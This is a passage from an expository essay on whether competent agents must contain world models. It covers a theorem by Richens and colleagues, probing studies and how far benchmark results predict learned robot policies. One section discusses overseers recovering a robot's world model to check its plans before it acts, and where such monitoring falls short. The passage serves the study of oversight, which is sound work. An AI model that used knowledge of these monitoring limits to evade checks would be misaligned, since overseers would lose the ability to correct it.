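Examples cannot settle how much an agent has to know, because each side can choose tasks that suit its case. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead use a proof to address whether an agent could become good at a wide range of tasks without learning how its world works.

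In their setting, the world is always in one of a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one. The agent chooses among at least two actions, and the world then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the chosen action. These probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model here is a list of all these probabilities, each accurate to within some error, and not just a record of the current state. Anyone who has the list can simulate the world.

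A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined into a sequence, and the number of sub-goals in the sequence is its depth, n. They can also be joined by "or". A cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room, in either order, and then return to its charger. This goal has a depth of 3, and either of two sequences achieves it.

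The theorem assumes only that the agent is competent, however it was built or trained. The agent's failure rate, δ, limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must achieve it at least 60 per cent of the time. The same δ has to hold for every goal up to depth n.

Write P for the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state, and P̂ for an estimate of it that someone calculates from the agent's policy alone. Theorem 1 states that, for any n greater than 1, there is a way to calculate the estimate so that

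$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose an action works half the time, so P is 0.5, and the agent handles goals of depth 51 perfectly, so δ is 0. The top of the fraction is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the bottom is 50. The error is at most √0.01, or 0.1, so the estimate lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If the agent achieves its goals only half as often as the best possible agent, δ is 0.5 and the bottom of the fraction falls to 25. The error can then be as large as √0.02, or about 0.14. Even a mediocre agent's policy therefore contains a good deal of information about the world, as long as the agent can pursue long goals.

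Precision is expensive, however. With a perfect agent, reducing the maximum error from 0.1 to 0.01 requires goals of depth 5,001.

### How a choice between two goals reveals a probability

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot succeeds in gripping a certain cup 70 per cent of the time, and a questioner wants to find this out without watching it grip anything. The questioner gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways: it can beep and then succeed in at most k of ten attempts, or flash a light and then succeed in more than k. The goal requires the same gripping action every time, so the robot cannot fail on purpose. It can only choose whether to beep or flash, and its choice reveals which outcome it judges more likely.

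The questioner asks about one value of k after another. When k is 6, the chance of more than six successes is 0.65, so a perfect robot flashes its light. When k is 7, the chance of more than seven is only 0.38, so it beeps. A perfect robot that switches to beeping at 7 must have a success rate between about 65 and 74 per cent. Dividing 7 by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.7.

An imperfect robot may switch from flashing to beeping at the wrong value of k, but it can't be far off. If δ is 0.5, it may choose the less likely alternative only if that is at least half as likely as the other. With k at 5, the chance of at most five successes is 0.15, which is less than half of 0.85, so the robot still has to flash. With k at 8, the same reasoning means it has to beep. It can therefore switch only at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

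Each attempt adds two sub-goals (getting into position to grip and producing the outcome), and the opening signal adds one more. Ten attempts therefore give a depth of 21, and 25 give the depth of 51 used in the earlier calculation. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model. The questioner must be able to give the policy goals and see its first action, but does not need access to its internal workings.

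Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 random steps through this world, ten for each record length. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Maximum depth of goals | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
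|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The recovered models were fairly accurate even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption of a limited failure rate. Asking about goals deeper than 200 hardly improved accuracy. The remaining error probably came from the agents themselves, which had tried each action in each state about 100 times on average after 10,000 steps. An estimate of a one-in-five chance from 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03.

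This test is weaker evidence about robots without models than it may appear, because the agents were model-based. Each one already contained a list of estimated probabilities and used it to plan. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model from the agents' choices alone. It does not show that a model forms in an agent that nobody designed to have one, and the paper relies on the theorem for that claim.

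### Room for Brooks's robots

The theorem does not apply to every competent robot. Theorem 2 concerns agents that pursue only the immediate outcome of their next action. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to produce the requested outcome, whether that action works nine times in ten or one time in ten. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this type need not reveal anything about those probabilities. Its choices would be equally correct in a world where all actions had the same effects, whatever those effects were.

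Genghis is close to this case. It raised its foot when a whisker touched a rock, and this only required raising the foot to be better than not raising it. Collecting cans took Herbert many more steps, but it was a single job, and a designer can work out the right sequence for a single job and build it in. The theorem is about agents that can pursue many different goals on request. Toto could travel to any landmark it had found, and it was the robot that had a map.

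Competence at long and varied goals therefore requires a model. The agent need not be good at everything, because the proof recovers each probability from a small family of bets about a single action and outcome. The theorem guarantees a model only of what the agent handles competently. For example, a robot that handles bets about cups well and bets about doors badly need only have learned about cups.

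Brooks had called a complete representation both unobtainable and unnecessary. The theorem implies that it cannot be both for a fully general agent in this setting. Such an agent's policy contains nearly everything about how its world responds to actions, so nobody can build the agent if those responses cannot be learned. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to generalise widely in the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of it. The theorem does not rule out Brooks's claim for robots with limited jobs, the only kind he had built. It is also compatible with much of his engineering, because the model may be implicit and spread across a whole network, with no central store.

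An agent needs still more knowledge to adapt to changes in its environment. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier one by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal model. Suppose a warning lamp and a hot plate always come on together. A robot can pursue any goal in that kitchen without knowing whether the plate switches on the lamp or the lamp switches on the plate. But if somebody unscrews the bulb, the robot needs to know this to predict whether the plate will still come on. So an agent that can adapt to sufficiently varied changes is less able to do without a model.

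### What the proof leaves open

A real robot meets few of the theorem's conditions exactly. It can observe only part of its surroundings, and its world has no obvious finite list of states. The probabilities of what its actions will lead to also change as its gripper wears out or someone waxes the floor. Richens and colleagues expect general agents to face tighter limits in more realistic worlds, but they did not prove it.

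The theorem establishes that an agent's policy contains the information in the model. It does not show how the policy produces its choices, or that the agent uses the model to make them. For example, a questioner could recover the probabilities from an enormous table that lists the right first action for every goal and every history, although no part of the table simulates anything or looks ahead.

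Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The original proof covers only agents that always do the same thing in the same circumstances. If an agent acts partly at random, its choices can show less of what it has learned. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two bets always has a one-half chance of success, which is at least half of the best possible chance. It can therefore have a failure rate (δ) of 0.5 on these goals even though its choices show nothing about what it has learned. Cifuentes shows that a model can still be recovered when δ is below 0.5, but with a looser limit on the error. For a perfect agent, 25 attempts and an even chance, the maximum error rises from 0.1 to about 0.18.

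The other change allows for agents that cannot fully observe the world. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The questioner states the goals in terms of the true states, so the agent can achieve one without detecting that it has. The agent also has unlimited time, so it can eventually reach the required state by moving at random. It needs knowledge only for its first action, when it picks the more likely bet.

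This extends the mathematics, but it applies less to robots than its title suggests. People usually have to state a robot's goals in terms of things it can detect, and Cifuentes points out that the result fails for such goals. If every state looks the same, a robot can perform perfectly on every goal about appearances while having no information about the states behind them. A time limit might also invalidate the result, because wandering at random would no longer be a good strategy.

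Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough. The agent can be asked to choose between aiming for one success and aiming for a run of failures. If a perfect agent prefers seven failures in a row to one success, but prefers one success to eight failures, the chance of success must be between about 0.19 and 0.20. Each of these goals has only two alternatives, whereas the original bets include every order in which the successes and failures could occur. The proof therefore requires the agent to be good at far fewer goals.

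In 1970, Roger Conant and Ashby published the good regulator theorem, claiming that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. People sometimes cite it as proof that every successful controller contains a model. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as orderly as possible must have a deterministic policy, meaning that it always responds to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby interpreted this mapping from states to actions as the model.

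A mapping of this sort can be uninformative. Suppose a machine has a reset button that always returns it to the same setting. A regulator that presses the button every time keeps the machine perfectly orderly and counts as a model under this interpretation. But because it does the same thing in every state, it can't be used to predict what the machine would do if the button were not pressed. Theorem 1 requires much more of the agent, but it yields a model that can be used to make such predictions.

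### Looking inside trained agents

Researchers can also look for a model in an agent's internal activity. They usually train a probe, a small program that predicts some fact about the world, such as where a piece is on a game board, from the activity of a trained network. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the activity contains information about that fact. Researchers can then test whether the network uses the information by altering the activity and checking whether the behaviour changes to match.

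The clearest example for robots involves simulated agents that cannot see. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Erik Wijmans and colleagues trained such agents to reach a given position in buildings they had never been in. They could sense only their own movement, and their networks had memory but no component designed for mapping. The agents reached the goal about 95 per cent of the time, often by following walls, and drew on memories of roughly the last thousand steps.

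Wijmans and colleagues then copied the memory of an agent that had finished its journey into a second agent and gave it the same start and goal. The second agent took shortcuts and avoided the first one's detours. The researchers could also reconstruct a map of the building's free space from the memory. The maps were selective, however, because the agents tended to forget places they had explored on a detour. These results support both sides of the dispute over Brooks, because the agents developed a map without being given one, but the map was incomplete.

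Probes also work on policies that control robot arms. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States and Integration into a Cognitive Architecture* (2025) examines OpenVLA, a learned policy that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. Hong Lu and colleagues trained probes to identify the properties and positions of objects during simulated pick-and-place tasks, and what the arm was doing to them. The probes were right more than 90 per cent of the time in most layers of the network. They then connected the probes to a symbolic program that could monitor the task as the robot performed it.

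These results establish less than Theorem 1 would if its conditions held, because information about where a bowl is does not amount to a model of what will happen if the arm pushes it. A probe's accuracy also needs to be compared with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. If a bowl is on the table in nine images out of ten, a probe that always outputs "on the table" is right 90 per cent of the time.

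Richens and colleagues point out that a probe needs access to the network's internal activity, and that people may have to retrain it when the agent or its surroundings change. Because the probe learns from labelled examples, it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the agent or in the probe. Richens and colleagues' own procedure, questioning the agent, avoids these problems but can miss knowledge that an agent has and uses badly. For example, a robot might plan too poorly for its choices to reveal its accurate record of where the cup is, but a probe could still find that record.

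### What an overseer could do with the model

If somebody can recover a model from a robot's policy, an overseer can use it to simulate the likely effects of an action before the robot takes it. Many AI safety proposals for checking an agent's plans need an accurate model of the world, and engineers may be unable to build one as quickly as agents improve. Richens and colleagues see recovered models as a way round this difficulty. A recovered model would get more accurate as the agent became more capable, so it would be most accurate for the agents that most need checking.

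If we assume instead that an agent chooses nearly the best actions according to its own model, the same procedure can recover that model from the agent's choices, including any mistaken expectations. An overseer might discover that a delivery robot acts as if its brakes worked as well on wet floors as on dry ones, and keep it off wet floors until somebody has retrained it.

The recovered model will still have gaps, some of them about dangerous events. Suppose a robot has a 1 per cent chance of dropping a pan of hot oil. For an agent that is perfect at goals 51 sub-goals deep, the theorem allows an error of up to 2 percentage points, so the estimate could be anything from 0 to about 3 per cent. An overseer who saw an estimate of 0 would conclude that the pan was safe. Guaranteeing an error of no more than 0.1 percentage points would require an agent that is perfect at goals nearly 20,000 sub-goals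 deep. Agents can be very successful without learning much about the rare events that safety often depends on.

The model also covers only the states the overseer thinks to ask about. If the list of states omits whether a child is in the kitchen, the recovered probabilities will not cover it either. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that "world model" is still loosely defined, and that a model need not capture every aspect of an environment to be useful. It should contain what matters for its purpose. A robot's training gives it information useful for its tasks, which may leave out things an overseer cares about.

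Size is another obstacle. The test world had 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities, which a person could look through in an afternoon. A world described by twenty yes-or-no facts has about a million states. With five actions, it would have more than five trillion probabilities, and the basic procedure requires several questions for each one. Richens and colleagues leave larger-scale methods to future research.

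An overseer could not predict a robot from its model of the world alone, even if the model were complete and readable. The model describes what follows from each action, but the robot's choice of action also depends on its goal and how well it pursues that goal. The questioner in the proof knows the goal because they set it. An overseer who finds a robot halfway down a corridor may have to guess its goal, and can use the model only to work out what would happen next if the guess were right.

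## Learned robot policies and how far tests predict their behaviour

Researchers have recovered whole world models only from agents in small test worlds, so anyone who wants to know how a new robot will behave has to test it. Programmers wrote every rule in the earlier robots Allen and Herbert, but most of the robots that drew attention in 2025 and 2026 run on neural networks trained on recorded demonstrations or through practice in simulation. Nobody can state in a sentence what such a network has learned, as one could with Herbert's rules.

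### From camera image to motor command

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) lists π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and OpenVLA as examples. OpenVLA, which Lu and colleagues probed for symbolic states, is the easiest to follow because its builders released its code and weights in 2024.

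OpenVLA controls a robot arm using an instruction, such as "put the carrot in the bowl", and one camera picture, 224 pixels square. Two image networks divide the picture into 256 patches and describe each patch as a list of numbers. A smaller network converts these lists into the format a language model uses for words. The language model, a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion adjustable weights, receives the picture and the instruction as one sequence. It continues the sequence with seven codes instead of the usual words. Three codes move the hand, three rotate it and one sets the gripper.

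Each code stands for one of 256 steps on a scale. If the forward scale ran from 2 centimetres back to 2 centimetres ahead, each step would be about 0.16 millimetres, and a code three-quarters of the way up would move the hand 1 centimetre forward. The arm's ordinary control software calculates how the joints must turn. The camera then takes another picture and OpenVLA repeats the calculation, keeping no record of earlier pictures. This cycle runs about six times a second on a fast graphics card.

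Its training data consisted of about 970,000 recorded demonstrations from many laboratories and many kinds of arm, mostly made by people operating the robots remotely. Write o_t for the picture at moment t, g for the instruction, a_t for the movement the operator made, and π for the probability that the policy gives to that movement. Training adjusted the weights to reduce

$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t, g)$$

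This total is small when the policy copies the operators closely, but it does not measure whether the carrot ended up in the bowl. A policy can copy very well on average and still fail, because one poor movement may put the arm in a position that no operator had to recover from. If each movement had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing this, about 18 per cent of 200-movement jobs would include at least one such movement.

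### Walking without looking

Six decisions a second are too few for a legged robot, which can fall before a large model responds. In *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), the Chinese outlet 机器之心 reports an attempt to use OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra to control a four-legged robot's walking directly, at 50 commands a second. The attempt lasted five seconds because the model was too slow. Engineers usually leave walking to a small, fast network trained in simulation.

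Kumar, Fu and colleagues built a learned controller for a small four-legged robot and described it in *RMA* (2021), short for "rapid motor adaptation". The controller uses no camera. In the first stage of training, a simulated robot learned by trial and error, with rewards for moving forward and penalties for wasted effort. The simulator kept changing the friction and height of the ground, the load on the robot's back and the strength of its motors. The controller received this information compressed into eight numbers. A hundred times a second, it combined them with the robot's joint angles and speeds, its tilt and which feet were touching the ground, and set a target angle for each of the twelve joints.

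A real robot can't get the slipperiness of the floor from a simulator, so in the second stage Kumar and colleagues trained another network to estimate the eight numbers from the last half-second of sensing and commands. The same command moves a leg differently on a slippery floor than on a dry one, so the leg's movement gives some information about the floor.

The researchers then put both networks on a real robot without further training. It crossed sand, mud and tall grass without failing in any trial, and it got down steps on a hiking trail in 70 per cent of trials, although the simulator had contained neither sinking ground nor steps. The eight numbers represent only those features of the ground that help the controller choose its next command, and the robot never builds a map of the terrain. The networks' weights stay fixed while the robot walks, so the rule by which its gait adapts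 to the ground does not change, and earlier tests still apply.

Controllers for humanoids are trained in a similar way. *Simulation and Human Mocap* describes HOVER, a network from Nvidia's GEAR Lab and its collaborators that learned in simulation to control a humanoid's whole body and then worked on real robots without retraining. It accepts several kinds of command, such as positions for the head and hands, angles for every joint, or just a direction and speed. These commands can come from a person with a joystick or from a vision-language-action model.

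### What these robots keep from Brooks

Brooks advised that robots should keep looking at the world, and OpenVLA does this more strictly than his own robots did. It chooses each action from its instruction and the current picture, without using earlier pictures. If somebody moves the bowl halfway through the job, the next picture shows it in its new place. But a picture of a pot of soup doesn't show whether the salt has been added, so OpenVLA cannot tell whether it has already done that step. Brooks's robot Herbert could at least use the position of its fingers to keep track of which half of its job it was doing.

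The walking controller keeps the tight link between sensing and movement, and the robot's contact with the ground supplies information that a symbolic robot would have needed to measure and store. But Kumar and colleagues trained the controller in simulation, whereas Brooks insisted on working in the real world from the start. They overcame much of his objection to simplified simulations by varying theirs so widely that real ground often fell within the range of simulated conditions.

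A learned policy such as OpenVLA also lacks separately tested behaviours, which is a bigger loss for anyone trying to predict the robot. Brooks debugged Allen's lowest layer and never changed it again. OpenVLA's skills all share the same 7 billion weights, so further training to improve its folding may also change how it pours. A careful tester would have to repeat the old tests after every update. A separate walking controller such as HOVER restores some of the division, because engineers can leave it unchanged while they retrain the model that commands it.

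### Written plans and predicted futures

A policy that chooses one movement after another has trouble with long tasks. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Step Toward World Models* that vision-language-action models do not explicitly generate future states, and argue that relying on these models alone limits how far ahead a robot can predict and reason.

One response is to put a planner on top again. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026), many humanoids now use an "embodied reasoning" model to write a high-level plan and a vision-language-action model to turn the plan into low-level commands. Google DeepMind says the combination can handle chores with hundreds of steps. This design is close to Gat's three-layer robot, with learned networks in place of the hand-written parts.

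Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes an upper model that can also verify whether a step has succeeded and suggest a correction. On tests of picking out the right moment in a task, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was 91.3 per cent accurate and its timing was off by 0.96 seconds on average. If coffee flowed at 30 millilitres a second, that would be an error of nearly 30 millilitres, which would matter much more in an espresso cup than in a jug. People can read a written plan before the robot moves, as they could with Shakey, but what the model writes may not match what determines its actions.

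Another response is to have the robot predict what its actions will do. Zhu explains how a policy and a world model fit together. Let h be everything the robot has sensed and done so far, g its task, a its next action and o′ what it will sense afterwards. If the task affects the future only through the action, then

$$p(a, o' \mid h, g) = \pi(a \mid h, g)\; p(o' \mid h, a)$$

The first factor on the right is the policy and the second is a world model. A "world-action model", such as the DreamZero system on Toropov's list, learns both together. One attraction is that it can learn from ordinary video, which is far more plentiful than recordings of robots. A video of someone tipping a glass does not record motor commands, so it cannot directly teach a robot which command to send, but it does show that water runs out of a tipped glass. Another attraction, according to Zhang and colleagues, is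 that a robot that can simulate the result of an action needs less trial and error in the real world, where mistakes can be expensive or unsafe.

Designers are bringing back the explicit world model that Brooks rejected, though in a learned and partial form. A predicted video can be wrong, as Shakey's list of boxes was, but these robots keep taking new pictures, so they can soon replace a wrong prediction.

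During 2026 some general-purpose language models also became usable as robot policies. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference picture, with striking results after five iterations. According to 机器之心, the model outputs positions for the hand, and conventional software calculates the joint angles. Anthropic had found that earlier models mostly failed when they drove the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller.

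Toropov compared several ways of connecting GPT-6 Astra to a two-armed robot. On the harder of two object-selection tests, the robot succeeded 90 per cent of the time when the model chose movements based on what it saw, against 30 per cent with a classical control program. When the model selected from a menu of ready-made movements, the robot succeeded only 25 per cent of the time, even on the easier test. Its behaviour would have been much easier to predict with the menu, because an engineer could have checked every movement on it. The more successful method cost about $5 per attempt and needed adjustments for the model's slow responses. *Robot-Use Agents* mentions the same delay and warns that such control may be less reliable than established robotic systems, which matters most where safety is at stake.

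### What the tests of November 2026 measured

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 10 November 2026) introduced a vision-language-action model, describing it as Google DeepMind's most capable so far. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, in which Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids moved loose metal brackets into containers. A reasoning model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and five-fingered hands. According to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, the robot had to pick the brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them.

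The reported success rate was 96 per cent, but 凤凰网科技 notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose how many trials there were, how long they took or how fast the line was moving. Neither article specifies whether one trial was a single bracket or a full set, so the figure could describe very different levels of reliability. Suppose a set has ten brackets and errors are independent. If 96 per cent is the rate per bracket, the robot completes only about two sets in three without error. If it is the rate per set, the robot handles about 99.6 per cent of individual brackets correctly.

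Google DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 tasks in the laboratory, and reported success rates 30 to 100 per cent higher than its predecessor's, depending on the type of task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success rose from 0 to 93 per cent at closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29 to 75 per cent at taking down a hanging mug and setting it on a table, and from 0 to 52 per cent at brushing rubbish into a dustpan. The robot's 96 per cent success rate with brackets therefore does not mean that it can sweep reliably.

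Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) is much more open about its design. It put general-purpose language models in control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model had five practice episodes at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote during them. It then faced ten new scenes per task, each with a different room, layout and lighting, and started each scene with a fresh copy of its notes.

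GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 episodes, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Few of the ten tasks had a success rate near 61 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. It succeeded in every episode of four tasks, which account for 40 of its 61 successes: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart, and walking to a goal without disturbing a package. Every other model also succeeded in every episode of the walking task. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, so GPT-6.2 Astra's other 21 successes must have come from 50 attempts at the remaining five tasks. One of those was loading a dishwasher, which all the models together managed in only five of 90 attempts.

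Results on real arms are similarly mixed, but they are improving quickly. In the robotics company XDOF's Ember-0 test, a two-armed robot attempts each of 16 tasks 30 times. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 量子位, reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6 per cent and that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2 per cent two months later. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) follows five sets of tests over a longer period. The share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent in a year, then to 43 per cent in the next three months. General language models now hold the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots.

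Playground calculates that if progress continues at the pace since September, within a year the best system will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, but the progress made in that time is a good reason not to treat any failure in these tables as permanent.

### Changing the scene or the wording

A test predicts behaviour in a new kitchen only if the robot responds to the things that matter in a kitchen. Researchers can check this by changing one feature of a test at a time. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with a popular set of tasks for a simulated arm, varying the lighting, the layout of the objects, the wording of the instruction, the background, the camera angle, the arm's starting position and the noise in the image. Several vision-language-action models had scored about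 95 per cent on the original tasks, but modest changes cut success to below 30 per cent in some cases. Moving the camera or the arm's starting position reduced success most, while changing the lighting had a fairly small effect on the better models.

Rewording the instruction made surprisingly little difference because, as Fei and colleagues found, the models tended to ignore it altogether. In the original test the scene alone was usually enough to identify the task, so a policy could score well without using the words. In a table of results, this insensitivity to wording would look like a strength.

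*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same weakness. When the researchers changed the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings, models that had scored above 90 per cent fell to zero. Some kept making the same grasping movement even when the researchers had swapped the target for an unrelated object or replaced the instruction with gibberish. Anyone who read Herbert's rules could predict that its hand would close on whatever broke its infrared beam, but researchers discovered this fault in the learned policies only by testing them with garbled instructions. A robot that ignores an instruction to pick up a spoon would presumably also ignore one to leave a knife alone.

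Both studies tested 2025 models on simulated arms, so their results are weak evidence of how well the best current systems perform, but their method is still valid. Artificial Analysis made memorising harder by changing every scene, down to details such as the melody or the chess puzzle. Its scores are therefore better evidence of how robots will perform in unfamiliar rooms. But we can't tell from them how much each change lowers performance, because there was no unchanged scene for comparison.

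Small changes in the task can affect success as much as changes in the scene. 机器之心 reports that GPT-6 Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Both tasks consist of picking something up and putting it somewhere, so a buyer who had seen only the first might well have expected the second to work.

### What a success rate does and does not predict

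If the 96 per cent from the Mercedes-Benz trial applied to each bracket, and each attempt was independent, the chance of handling n brackets in a row without a mistake would be 0.96ⁿ. For 50 brackets this is 0.13, so about seven in eight such runs would contain at least one error.

The odds improve considerably if the reasoning model checks the work. Suppose it detects nine failures in ten and the robot gets one more try, again with a 96 per cent chance of success. The chance of failure on each bracket is then 0.04 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04), or about 0.5 per cent, and the chance of getting 50 in a row right is 76 per cent. This is probably the best argument for adding a model that verifies each step, but it holds only where the robot can try again, which is possible after dropping a bracket but not after spilling hot oil.

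Treating the attempts as independent is a strong assumption. A robot that handled 24 of 25 equally common bracket types perfectly and always dropped the other would also score 96 per cent. But its errors would be easy to predict, and a worker could take over that one type. A list of the failed attempts is therefore often more useful than the percentage.

An outside event can also make many robots fail at once. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's driverless taxis were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm this first. They crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, but so many asked for help at once that the staff fell behind, and taxis waiting for a reply blocked the streets. The arrangement had worked in smaller outages,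 and testing one car at one such junction would not have revealed the problem.

When a test produces no failures at all, the failure rate may still be well above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

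The approximation is good once n is more than about 30.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's ten perfect performances on the toy piano are thus compatible with a failure rate of one in four. A hospital that wanted evidence of fewer than one failure in 10,000 would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. XDOF can run 480 trials a day with six robots, so it would need about two months. Its tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra were also about two months apart, so the developer might well have replaced the model by the time the trials were finished.

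Even the bound from 300 trials holds only for conditions like those in the trials. Suppose a robot succeeds 99 per cent of the time in ordinary light and 40 per cent of the time when the sun shines into its camera. If glare affects 5 per cent of the test trials, the robot will score about 96 per cent. Beside a west-facing window with glare half the time, the same robot would succeed only about 70 per cent of the time. More trials in the original room would make the 96 per cent figure more precise, but no better at predicting how the robot performs by the window.

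Another limit is that one model's successes or failures may not predict how a new model will perform. Before GPT-6.2 Astra, various models had made 143 valid attempts at unfolding a T-shirt in Ember-0, and all had failed. By the same arithmetic, their overall chance of success was probably below about 2 per cent. That bound was correct for those models, but it did not carry over to GPT-6.2 Astra, which unfolded the shirt. It also tied a knot in a rope, another task no AI model had previously completed in the test.

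Like any outcome prediction, a success rate covers only what the tester chose to score. Artificial Analysis counts a coffee-making attempt as a success if at least 150 millilitres of water pass through the dripper and the robot spills no more than 5 per cent, so its success rate takes spills into account. XDOF has people record bad grasps and collisions as well as successes, which is more informative for people who have to stand near the robot.

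### Brooks on dexterity

Brooks is one of the best-known sceptics about learned humanoids. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that robots will not learn to use their hands as skilfully as humans by watching videos of people. Companies such as Figure and Tesla expected that enough video would teach robots this skill. Brooks calls the belief that humanoids will match people at manual work within decades "pure fantasy thinking".

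Brooks starts with what the recordings leave out. Video shows where fingers go but not how hard they press. When people operate a robot remotely to produce demonstrations, they get little or no feedback about force or touch. Brooks endorses a list of such shortcomings by Benjie Holson, a colleague at his warehouse-robot company, Robust.AI. The list also includes coarse finger control and a precision of only 1 to 3 centimetres, which is good enough for folding towels.

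Supporters of the video approach reply that learning from large amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, each after experts had spent decades on hand-built methods. Brooks accepts those successes but thinks people misdescribe them. Before a speech system learns anything, for example, engineers cut the sound into short frames and split it into frequency bands. Their methods grew out of telephone research into what a listener needs to hear, so they keep the information the system needs. On this view, video has already lost the information a robot needs, so training on more of it will not help.

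This is a good argument about human video, but it depends on the assumption that a camera cannot pick up the effects of force, and often it can. A sponge flattens, a key that has missed its slot stops moving, and a slipping mug changes its angle. How much a policy can learn from such signs has to be tested, and the evidence has gone against Brooks's side faster than Holson expected. Holson had drawn up a set of challenges for humanoids, including hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he acknowledges that he "wildly underestimated" what vision and simple grippers could do. The company Physical Intelligence had got robots to insert a key and spread peanut butter without force sensing, which Holson had thought both tasks would need.

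These robots learned from recordings of operators controlling them through each task hundreds of times, rather than from watching people's hands. The recordings therefore contained the robot's own commands, adjusted by someone who could see when a push was too weak. The results undermine the claim that such tasks require touch, but they are weaker evidence that ordinary video of people would have been enough to teach the robots.

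Brooks also dismissed language models in robotics. The forum post *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* quotes him as saying that language "is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way". That claim now looks wrong given the models at the top of Playground's index, though they also process images, and that ability may matter most. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, which fits Brooks's view, but over the next three months the odds it calculates for the leading policy on those tasks rose 21-fold.

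Brooks's formal prediction is more careful than his essay's title. He predicts that "deployable dexterity" will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, nine years from now. To be deployable, a hand has to survive months of work as well as perform in a video. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. The Mercedes-Benz trial, with five-fingered hands on working production lines, is the most direct challenge to this so far, but it was a proof of concept of undisclosed length. The simulated humanoid left the washing machine empty, which also suggests that soft, tangled objects are still hard for language models to handle.

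## What can be proved about a robot that has no world model

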